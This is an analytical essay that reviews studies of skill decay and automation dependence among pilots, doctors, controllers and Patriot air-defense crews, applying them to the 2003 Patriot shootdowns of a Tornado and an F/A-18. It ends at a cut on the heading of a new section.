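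Gunners finished the course with acceptable aim but were poor at identifying aircraft and choosing a response. A researcher who looked only for decay would have found it in their aiming and concluded that their judgment was stable, even though it was already poor when the course ended.

Other soldiers did lose judgment they once had. The Army's artillery school trains forward observers, who estimate where a target is so that the guns can hit it. According to Litton Mellonics, graduates six months out of the course misplaced targets by an average of 612 meters, while students on their first attempt had been off by 382 meters. Conditions in the field may have been harder than on the course, which would exaggerate the loss.

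The work of Navy sonar operators is closer to classifying a track. Wetzel, Konoske and Montague (1983), in *Estimating Skill Degradation for Aviation Antisubmarine Warfare Operators (AWs)*, tested 20 trainees at the end of a four-week course on identifying vessels by their sound. The trainees spent the next 25 days on other things, then took an equally difficult version of the test.

| Part of the test | End of course | 25 days later |
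|---|---|---|
| Recognizing facts | 86% | 79% |
| Calculations | 81% | 56% |
| Analyzing a picture of the sound | 87% | 76% |
| Working through the analysis systematically | 77% | 61% |
| Naming the target | 85% | 74% |

Every decline was statistically significant except the last, in naming the target. Scores for naming the target still fell by 11 points, about as much as those for analyzing the picture. They varied more, though, and with 20 people that left the result uncertain, so classification skill may well have faded like the rest.

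The trainees said afterwards that they had trouble with the analysis but remembered the pictures, which the school drew from a small library, and the answers that went with them. Wetzel and colleagues therefore recommended testing with unfamiliar pictures. An air-defense crew could likewise pass a drill by recognizing a scenario it has seen before, and then not know how to assess a friendly jet that behaves unlike any scenario it has practiced.

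Air traffic controllers watch tracks on a radar screen, so they should be a good comparison, but the one study here is very small. In *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, 2022), five Dutch military controllers completed a busy simulated session, trained, and took another test two to four months later. At the end of each session, a landing aid failed and the controller had to talk an aircraft down by radar, which controllers rarely do in real life.

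Instructors' scores averaged 7.0 out of 10 both times. Scores for handling complex traffic fell from 6.8 to 6.2 and for prioritizing from 7.4 to 6.6, while scores for the rare radar procedure stayed at about 7.5. With only five people, these differences could be due to chance, and the researchers ran no statistical test.

One controller's score on complex traffic fell from 7 to 5 after three and a half months. Eye tracking showed that the controller's gaze covered a smaller part of the screen in the second session. Ten Hove and colleagues think the controller may have fixated on the aircraft in conflict and neglected the others. The same controller needed 31 radio instructions to bring the aircraft down, against an average of 16, and the instructor still gave a passing score. In a Patriot van, that narrowing would impair the first step of an engagement, noticing that something else on the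 screen looks wrong.

Sonar trainees lost 11 to 16 points on analysis in 25 days, and soldiers on the two newer command computers lost about ten points in five to eight weeks. The tests differ too much to properly rank which skills fade first, but the results count against the hope that judgment lasts longer than memory of procedures.

### Crews of three

Research on how teams forget is scarce. Arthur and colleagues searched for work on skill decay published from 2012 to mid-2024 and found 67 papers on individuals and three on teams. Their oil-rig experiment is relevant because its teams were the size of a Patriot control crew and the same students worked both alone and together.

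In a solo mission, one student ran all nine units: three rig workers, three helicopters and three boats. In a team mission, the students planned for two minutes, then each ran the three units of one type and talked to the others over a headset. Scores depended on how many survivors they treated and rescued and how many oil valves they shut. The table shows how scores changed on the first mission of each type after the break, with and without a mission of the other type beforehand. Its scores are estimates from the study's statistical model, so they differ a little from the raw averages.

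| First mission of its type after the break | End of training | After the break | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, with no warm-up | 207 | 114 | 45% |
| Team, after one solo mission each | 234 | 199 | 15% |
| Individual, with no warm-up | 114 | 60 | 47% |
| Individual, after one team mission | 123 | 69 | 44% |

Teams that started together lost 93 points and individuals lost 54, but the teams had higher scores to begin with. Both lost about the same share of their starting score, so working in a team neither reduced nor increased forgetting among these students.

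Warming up alone improved team performance, but ten minutes of warming up in a team did not measurably improve individual performance. Arthur and colleagues explain this by what each mission makes people practice. A student working alone has to run all three roles, and so relearns what the other two members will need, while a student in a team refreshes only one role.

Scores also fell with the length of the break, which ranged from 40 to 169 days. Each extra day lowered them by about 0.6 points, or 18 points a month.

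The warm-up result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Arthur and colleagues describe it as a serendipitous finding. Teams also returned in the same order in which they had trained, so the two groups already differed before the break. The estimated benefit was 1.1 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.8, so the effect could be small or very large.

In earlier experiments by Cooke and others, which Arthur and colleagues summarize, three-person teams controlling a simulated drone lost some of their coordination within ten weeks, though they soon regained it. How the members interacted explained more of the loss than how competent each one was. If so, solo practice would not fix the main problem. These findings may not conflict with the oil-rig result, because the oil-rig score counted survivors and valves and did not measure coordination, so a team could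 recover its score while its members still communicated poorly.

A tank experiment from the 1970s supports the view that individual roles matter most. According to Litton Mellonics, researchers reshuffled some of the crews in a battalion that had just completed its annual gunnery tests. Soldiers who kept their usual positions but worked with unfamiliar crewmates scored about as well as intact crews. Crews whose members also had to change positions did significantly worse. This is mildly reassuring for Patriot and Aegis crews, which change members often, at least for tasks as well rehearsed as tank gunnery.

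Members of a Patriot crew also depend on each other differently than members of the oil-rig teams do. The lieutenant has to decide to launch and the assistant has to act, so one rusty person can hold up the shot. But it may take only one of the three crew members to notice a wrong label and speak up. If each had a 70 percent chance of noticing, independently of the others, all three would miss the error about 3 percent of the time. If decay cut each chance to 50 percent, they would all miss it 12.5 percent of the time, more than four times as often. Both figures would be higher in practice because the three look at the same tracks and went through similar training, so their chances of noticing are not independent.

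### Whether forgotten procedures matter

A defender of current practice could accept all of this and still consider the procedural losses unimportant. Button sequences are short, the console or a manual can prompt the next step, and people relearn them in minutes. The Chaparral gunners kept their skills when they had a manual at hand, and the oil-rig students working alone were back above their old scores by their third mission. On this view, judgment is the skill that matters, and the studies of consoles have mostly measured the wrong one.

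The objection is largely right, but it depends on sequences being short and crews having time to recover. Preparing and firing Nike-Hercules, an older Army air-defense missile, took 92 steps at one of its consoles. Prompts also take time to read, and a crew facing a ballistic missile may not have time to look anything up. The captains could use their system's help function on the retest. Those who did averaged 66 percent, apparently on the more lenient score that gives credit for each part of a task, against 79 percent for those who didn't. The captains who used it probably did so because they were lost, so it may have helped them, but not enough to close the gap.

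Judgment is also much harder to test. A launch sequence is either right or wrong, but a crew that holds fire on a doubtful track may have decided well on what it knew, even if the track turns out to be a missile. Tracks are rarely mislabeled in service, so a fair test needs many invented examples that the crew has not seen before. When Graves and colleagues tested a computer-based trainer for Patriot decision-making, the improvement they reported came from soldiers' ratings of their own skills, which can rise with confidence even if decisions get no better. Those ratings rose significantly in six of 11 areas.

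None of the people in these retention studies worked a Patriot or Aegis console, and many had just finished a short course, so they probably lost more skill than an experienced crew would. Among the infantry captains, the six who had never used the system before were the only group whose score for parts of tasks fell significantly. But Graves and colleagues write that the Army trains most air defenders more in the technical operation of their system than in making decisions, and that experts often develop their judgment over a whole career. A lieutenant can therefore be practiced at running the equipment but still be a beginner at judging tracks and questioning the system. In that case, the steep losses of the sonar trainees may be a fair guide to how much of that judgment is lost.

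## Whether supervising an automated system counts as practice

A crew on watch spends hours reading the display, following tracks and talking to headquarters. The argument's third premise is that this work doesn't exercise the skills needed in an engagement. It probably does give the crew practice at recognizing ordinary traffic, but probably not at overruling the system, which a quiet watch almost never requires. The evidence is indirect. It comes from pilots, doctors and students, and the most widely discussed study of doctors is weak.

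### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the premise. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial plants where operators watch automatic controls and take over in abnormal conditions.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, chiefly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Operators who only monitor get no practice at controlling the process, so their timing gets worse. Their knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing whether the action worked. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running does, and automation has taken away the practice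 that would have prepared them for it.

Bainbridge also worried that later generations would never acquire the skills that the first people to monitor automated plants had gained as manual operators. Patriot crews now include that later generation, since a lieutenant who joined a battery in 2026 never worked on Hawk, the less automated missile system that preceded Patriot.

She limited her argument by noting that where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it in their normal work. So supervision can count as practice, but only if it often makes people think and act. The most successful automated systems rarely do, which is why she concluded that their operators may need the most training.

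Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, with little data on its central point. It cites studies comparing experienced and inexperienced operators to show what an operator loses. None of those studies followed the same operators through a long period of monitoring.

Hawley applies the argument to Patriot and distinguishes skill decay, the slow loss of proficiency, from out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity. An unfamiliar supervisor has a poor grasp of the current situation because the system has been doing the work. This can happen within minutes, even to a well-practiced operator. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A good briefing at the start of a shift helps with unfamiliarity but can't restore a skill.

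Hawley adds that automation often raises the level of knowledge operators need, because they must understand how the system reaches its decisions to know when to overrule it. He writes that long periods of supervision don't always develop or maintain the skills needed for extreme situations. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still got into trouble when events departed from the script. This result fits his argument, but it could also mean that nobody had taught the crews to handle such events.

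### Three crews, one year

In a thought experiment, three Patriot crews finish training with equal scores. For the next year, one crew watches live air traffic in automatic mode and never needs to step in. Another spends the same hours authorizing or refusing every simulated shot, including some at friendly aircraft that the computers have mislabeled. The third does other work and never sits at a console. At the end of the year, all three face the same unfamiliar case, a friendly jet labeled as a missile, and only their first attempt counts.

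| Premise | Watching crew | Authorizing crew | Absent crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused skills fade | Loses whatever watching doesn't use | Keeps most of what it practices | Loses some of everything |
| Engagement skills fade quickly | Any loss shows within months | Little loss | Loss shows within months |
| Supervising doesn't exercise them | Does as badly as the absent crew | Does clearly better than the others | Does as badly as the watching crew |
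| Crews once had the skills | Starts well, so has something to lose | Starts well | Starts well |

If the last premise is false, the watching and absent crews start low and stay low, while the authorizing crew may improve. Someone who tested the crews only at the end of the year would see the same ranking either way and might mistake a lack of training for decay.

The third premise depends on how the watching crew compares with the absent one. If they do equally badly, watching is worthless as practice. Comparing the watching crew with the authorizing crew shows how much skill is lost to the automation. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling by a similar comparison, in which people deciding without the algorithm's help do worse than they would have if they had never received it. Testing only the watching crew, before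 and after its year, would therefore not be enough, because its score could change for other reasons.

The result also depends on which targets the authorizing crew sees. If every simulated target really were hostile, that crew would spend the year approving engagements and never practice rejecting one.

### People who mostly watch

*The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) is one of the few direct tests of whether monitoring a system counts as practice at controlling it. Eighteen people either controlled a moving display or monitored it, and tried to detect changes in how the system responded. Those who controlled it detected the changes faster and more accurately. Practice at controlling also improved people's performance when they later monitored the system, but practice at monitoring didn't help them when they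 had to take control.

This supports Bainbridge, though the task was very different from operating an air-defense console. People who steer something by hand can feel a change in its response, but a Patriot operator doesn't steer anything. Kessel and Wickens had already set out to separate the contributions of feel and sight in *The Internal Model*. According to MITRE's review of research on failure detection, some experiments by other researchers favored automatic control, although Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found that passive monitors were generally slower to detect a failure and recover from it.

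Airline pilots are a better comparison for a working crew, because they supervise automation for a living. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator, removing different parts of the automation to see which skills remained. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, including about 620 in the past year.

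The pilots could still fly by hand. On the arrival, they left the assigned course once in 48 chances without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, and never with the autopilot. They missed seven of 48 assigned speeds without these aids and four of 48 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet only two of the 16 said they ever practiced with all of these aids off. They had the most trouble flying by hand when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

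The pilots' navigation was worse. The researchers switched off the computer that tracks the route and had them find their way with radio beacons, a method that all 16 had learned and none still practiced. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made no errors. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots made the serious mistakes because they failed to keep track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

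The researchers then made instruments fail, having secretly disabled the system that warns of such faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed from course or altitude, or neared a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

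Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but many didn't follow up by comparing the suspect instrument with a working one. In the airspeed case, half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times. A Patriot operator could similarly notice and report that a track looks odd, but fail to make the one check that would show whether it was mislabeled.

Casner and colleagues link these weaknesses to how the pilots supervised. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what they were thinking about. When the navigation computer was on, 20 percent of the answers had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 5 percent when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills by following along with the automation and lose them by leaving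 it to itself. If so, supervising counts as practice for people who do it actively.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, so nobody knows how well the same people navigated when they used beacons every day. Pilots who are less interested in the details of flying might both daydream more and navigate worse, without one causing the other. The correlations are also imprecise because the study included 16 pilots.

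An older experiment helps with the missing comparison. Casner and colleagues report that Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand control held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. Pilots who flew hundreds of hours a year with automation had the same weaknesses. If the third premise is right, absent crews and watching crews should show this same pattern. However, the two groups of pilots took different tests, so the size of their losses can't be compared.

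Even the reassuring result on hand-flying is uncertain. The Flight Safety Foundation describes another airline study in which pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill but flew every maneuver below the standard for a U.S. airline pilot's certificate. Air-defense crews may also be poor judges of their own readiness.

### People who still do part of the work

Fighter pilots are more like the authorizing crew because they fly and fight in simulated battles as part of their normal duty. Holt, Schreiber and colleagues (2011), in *Examining Operational Skill Decay*, trained teams of four F-16 pilots for a week in networked simulators, sent them back to their squadrons, and retested each team after either three or six months, assigned at random. Of the 27 teams that signed up, 18 finished (72 pilots).

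The researchers expected decay and found almost none. No measure of how the battles ended changed significantly, including enemy bombers stopped, pilots lost and missile hits. The few significant changes made little sense. On five measures of how well the pilots kept enemy aircraft at a safe distance, teams got worse after three months but better after six. For example, the time enemies spent inside a dangerous range worsened by 42 percent for the three-month teams but improved by 52 percent for the six-month teams.

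Holt and colleagues strongly suspect that decay took place and that they failed to detect it. They offer several reasons:

- Eighteen teams are too few to detect a modest loss.
- Nearly all the missions at the end of the training week succeeded, so the scores couldn't register any skill beyond that level.
- The pilots were experienced, with an average of 930 hours in the F-16.
- Some teams may have prepared for the return visit.
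- Above all, the pilots kept training in between.

The last reason, that the six-month teams may have been in a busy period of training, is the most important and the hardest to check. The researchers asked pilots to log their activities on a website every week, but none completed the log, so the researchers can't tell whether training explains the improvement.

These explanations are reasonable, but all of them came after the expected result failed to appear. The safest conclusion is that experienced pilots on normal duty didn't lose enough skill in three to six months for this test to detect. That supports the prediction for the authorizing crew, which keeps doing the work, but provides little evidence about the watching crew. Holt and colleagues were worried about pilots who fly long, uneventful patrols on deployment, which is much closer to a quiet watch in a Patriot van, but they tested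 pilots on normal training routines.

Doctors provide a more recent and more disputed case. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The clinics switched the AI on or off by date, so the same 19 doctors kept doing some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 they did without it in the three months after. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

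The drop looks alarming because every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), said the extra work could have tired or hurried the doctors, and doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months.

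*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that other results in the study also fit poorly with a loss of skill. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the number of advanced ones didn't change. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back on their own.

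A further reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. In earlier trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have found fewer of them. Either explanation is simpler than supposing that the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a drop in unaided detection, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

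Even if the drop is real, disuse is an unlikely cause. Almost half of the later examinations took place without AI, an average of 34 per doctor in three months. The doctors never stopped practicing the unaided skill, but they may have changed how they searched. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this kind of change "skill reallocation," meaning that people practice less of what a tool does reliably and turn their attention to other things. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for better trials.

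One such trial has since found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
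|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. The inexperienced doctors found more with its help, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they found about as much afterward as they had before using it.

The trial doesn't conclusively refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, its results are consistent with a true drop of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The order of the phases was fixed, so ordinary learning over the months could have hidden a loss, especially among the beginners. Most of the doctors also did dozens of unaided examinations in the final phase, and some did more than 200, which gave them a chance to recover. Averaging over all those examinations could hide a poor start like that of the oil-rig students,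 whose first mission back was much worse than their third. Pedersen and colleagues themselves suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days.

Controlled experiments on AI help have shown losses over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave 354 people 15 fraction problems and gave a randomly chosen 191 of those people an AI assistant. They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Those who had used it did worse and gave up more readily. People don't forget fractions during one short session, so the assistant must mainly have affected their effort or what they learned from the problems. This is closer to out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity than to decay.

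Such results are also not universal. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss of skill. And the comparison can mislead when people choose whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, but the ones who asked may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with.

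### What a quiet watch may preserve

The best reply to the third premise is that monitoring is the crew's job. The crew has to know what normal traffic looks like and notice when something doesn't fit, and it practices both by watching real aircraft every day. The most dangerous error is to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and the crew has seen thousands of friendly aircraft. An operator who knows how jets usually return from a mission is more likely to question a wrong label than someone who has spent the year in an office.

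This is a good reason to expect the crew that watches to do better than the absent one. Kessel and Wickens found that monitoring prepared people poorly for taking control, but that doesn't show it prepares them poorly for more monitoring. The airline pilots, who monitored all the time, noticed nearly every fault.

But a quiet watch gives crews little practice in the steps that follow noticing an error. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a crew sees 200 tracks per shift and works 150 shifts a year, and that the computers mislabel one track in 100,000. The crew would see 30,000 tracks a year and could expect 0.3 errors, so about three-quarters of such crews would go a year without one. Even if errors were ten times as common, a crew would get only about three chances a year to practice catching them.

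A crew that accepts a wrong label while its launchers are on standby may also never learn of the mistake, because nothing happens. Bainbridge thought that people build knowledge of a process through feedback, which is missing here. A pilot who trusts a faulty altimeter at least hears an alarm when the aircraft strays. Air-defense crews are more like doctors, who aren't told that day about a growth they overlooked.

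Pilots and doctors do some routine work manually, while air defenders in automatic mode do not. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, the Polish doctors worked without AI about half the time, and the F-16 pilots trained in simulated battles. This practice may partly explain any skills these groups kept, so their results are too optimistic a guide to a crew that only watches.

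However, the comparison with airline pilots exaggerates the danger in one respect, because most air defenders drill between watches, while none of the pilots still practiced navigating by beacon.

Some crews will also get more practice from a watch than others. An Aegis crew in busy waters has to identify unknown aircraft and query doubtful tracks again, so it makes real identifications even on days when nobody fires. When there is little air traffic, a Patriot crew in automatic mode may go a whole shift without identifying an aircraft.

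## Skill lost, skill never learned, and other causes of error: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The argument's fourth premise is that crews once had engagement skills and that real engagements show they have lost them. The best-known evidence for this comes from the Iraq war of 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Those were two of only 11 engagements by US batteries in that war.

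The public record suggests that the Patriot crews made these mistakes mainly because the Army had taught them to trust the computers and had never taught them the judgment they needed. Skill decay may also have contributed, but nobody outside the Army can tell, because no public record compares the same crew's performance at two different times.

### Five things that look like skill decay

A crew that fires at a friendly jet may have lost a skill, but at least five other problems could lead to the same shot:

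- The soldiers never learned to question the computers' labels.
- Skilled soldiers moved to other jobs and beginners took their seats. The battery then gets worse although no individual has forgotten anything.
- The crew's vigilance lapsed after hours of watching a quiet display.
- The crew was out of the loop and didn't know what the system was doing.
- The crew trusted the system so much that it didn't make a check it was able to make.

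A refresher course would help with skill decay but would do little for a tired crew. The table gives a test for telling each cause from the others. Every test uses a friendly aircraft that the computers have labeled as a missile.

| Cause | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | Give the same crew equally hard, unfamiliar cases at certification and after a gap | Good score at certification, worse on the first attempt later |
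| Skill never learned | Give unfamiliar cases on the day the crew certifies | Poor score from the start |
| Turnover | Compare the battery's scores over time with those of the people who stayed | The battery's score falls but theirs does not |
| Lapsed vigilance | Present a case late in a quiet watch, with and without a warning | The crew misses it unless warned |
| Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity | Freeze the display, ask what the system is doing, then brief the crew and resume | The crew can't say, but does well once briefed |
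| Excessive trust | Show the same track with and without the computers' label | The crew judges the unlabeled track correctly but accepts the wrong label |

A crew could have several of these problems at once. The certification score also has to come from cases that test the skill in question. A crew that scored 95 percent on launch drills has not shown that it could recognize a mislabeled jet, so a later failure to recognize one wouldn't be evidence of decay.

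### The Tornado

A Patriot missile destroyed the Tornado at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 as the aircraft was returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Its pilot and navigator, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

Before the battery's computers labeled the Tornado, its IFF transponder had stopped working, probably because of a power failure, although it seemed normal to the men on board, FlightGlobal reports. Vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were also still on their way to the Gulf, so the battery was operating by itself. The reports call this "autonomous mode," which is not the same as automatic mode.

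The computers labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal and so threatens the battery itself. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, the system's criteria included speed, altitude and angle of descent, and were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world. The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming directly at them. An IFF query brought no valid reply, and they fired in self-defense.

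It is unclear how long the crew had to think. The Cove puts three minutes between the label and the aircraft's destruction. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's program for fitting equipment to its users, gives a decision time of less than ten seconds. Both figures could be right if the longer one includes the missile's flight and other time when the crew had no decision to make. A skilled operator might notice within three minutes that the track doesn't behave like a missile, but would barely have time in ten seconds to say that something looks odd.

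US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403*, a user-contributed entry, lists eight contributory factors from the British inquiry. Only one mentions crew training, which it combines with firing doctrine. The others include the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation and the routing of aircraft.

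### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, and this arrangement helped cause the next shootdown.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back from central Iraq to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* and Hawley describe what happened on the ground:

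1. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command center.
2. The center accepted the report and treated the track as a missile.
3. The tactical director, who oversaw the batteries from the center, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare.
4. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
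5. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the expected target. It found no ballistic missile there, but it did find White's jet.

Accounts differ on what the operators were looking at. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command said a battery mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley writes that radar interference had produced a false track and that White happened to be in the wrong place.

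Skill could have helped more with a mislabeled jet than with a false track. The jet still moves like a jet, which a skilled operator might notice. A false track may look just like a missile, and reports from two batteries would have seemed to confirm it.

Some operators did know that the system could display targets that didn't exist. A CBS report, which the AI Incident Database also quotes, describes a Patriot crew in the same war seeing spurious ballistic missiles and wondering whether they were real.

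An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement, because it found there was enough evidence to do so after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted. He doubts the launch crew even knew it had hit an F/A-18.

### What the tests suggest

Nobody has published results from tests like those above for the crews involved, so the next table contains only inferences from the accounts.

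| Cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | Unknown | Unknown, though the standby arrangement was less than two weeks old |
| Skill never learned | Likely, since reports describe the operators as newly trained | Likely if the director had never learned what the order would do |
| Turnover | Possible | Possible |
| Lapsed vigilance | Unlikely, since the crew saw the track and acted | Unlikely, since both batteries reported the track |
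| Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity | Possible, but missing equipment also cut the crew off | Possible, if the director had lost track of the batteries' mode |
| Excessive trust | Likely, since the crew accepted the label | Likely, since the batteries and the center accepted the track |

The Patriot crews noticed the tracks and responded quickly, but they missed evidence that the tracks' labels were wrong. Trust in automation explains that error better than a lapse of attention, which best explains a crew missing a track altogether. Vigilance still got the most attention at first. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He also complained about "absolute trust in automation."

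The Tornado shootdown is a poor example of skill decay for another reason. People whose skills have faded usually depart from their training, for example by skipping a step or taking too long. Central Command found that this crew had followed its procedures, and Hawley says that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. A crew that had just been retrained in the same procedures would probably have fired too, and perhaps sooner.

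The strongest case for skill decay is the order to ready the launchers. Hawley writes that the tactical director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or didn't remember, in the heat of the moment, that a ready launcher would fire. Not knowing the current mode would be out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity. Forgetting what the order would do could be skill decay, but it could also be a slip under pressure by someone who would have remembered an hour earlier.

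The timing makes decay less likely. Commanders introduced the standby arrangement after the Tornado's loss, so the director had at most 11 days to learn and forget it. Long before then, however, Patriot in automatic mode already fired when a launcher became available, and the director might have learned this years earlier and not used it since. An investigator would need evidence that the director once knew this to call the error skill decay, and no published account provides any.

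### What the inquiries blamed

The Army's board of inquiry put much of the blame on training. It criticized the Army for teaching "rote drills" when crews needed to use judgment, and it called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard."

That standard was the entry-level crew certification (Hawley and Mares, 2007, *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*). Air-defense experts whom Hawley and Mares interviewed often compared it to a learner's permit. A crew could pass by handling ordinary attacks in which tracks were what they appeared to be, so passing did not show that a crew had the skill needed in 2003.

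Hawley's own investigation began in 2004 at Vane's request. His team read the boards' documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train. Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions made long before the war:

- Designers automated much of the work without establishing which tasks would remain for the crew, or whether people could do them.
- Tests showed that the computers sometimes mislabeled tracks, but this information didn't reach crews' training or procedures.
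- Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 encouraged a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."
- Training rewarded crews for completing drills.
- The Army often put inexperienced people in key seats, both in the batteries and in the battalion command post.

Excessive trust and missing knowledge are hard to separate here. A soldier who has never heard that the labels can be wrong has little reason to check them, and the Army's culture discouraged doubt. In the test that removes the label, such a soldier might judge the track correctly, which would suggest that excessive trust caused the error. But a soldier who also never learned how a returning jet differs from a missile would misjudge the track with or without the label.

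Hawley also thinks training was too short. He and Mares note that Israel took at least 31 months to certify a Patriot tactical control officer, and the United States took 28 to 40 months to certify a controller of high-altitude air traffic. One American Patriot battalion expected its crews to complete the advanced level within 270 days of arriving. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the longer figures include time at school and the 270 days do not. But even with several months of school added, the American crews' training would still be much shorter.

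Hawley and Mares support their call for more training with the psychologist Donald Norman's rule of thumb that entry-level expertise takes 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. The rule isn't based on Patriot crews, so it doesn't establish how many hours a lieutenant needs to learn to recognize a mislabeled jet.

Hawley had a personal stake in this diagnosis. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on automatic mode, and he says his arguments had no effect. A warrant officer on the team that investigated the shootdowns later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. He might naturally see the accidents as confirming his warning, but the Army board independently criticized the training, and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called for practice on confusing scenarios with surprises.

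Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* describes the main human failing as a loss of effective control, meaning that the crews were no longer really making the decisions. This diagnosis is not mainly about forgetting, because people can lose control over a decision without losing any skill if the system and its rules leave them little part in it.

### The Air Force takes over the decision

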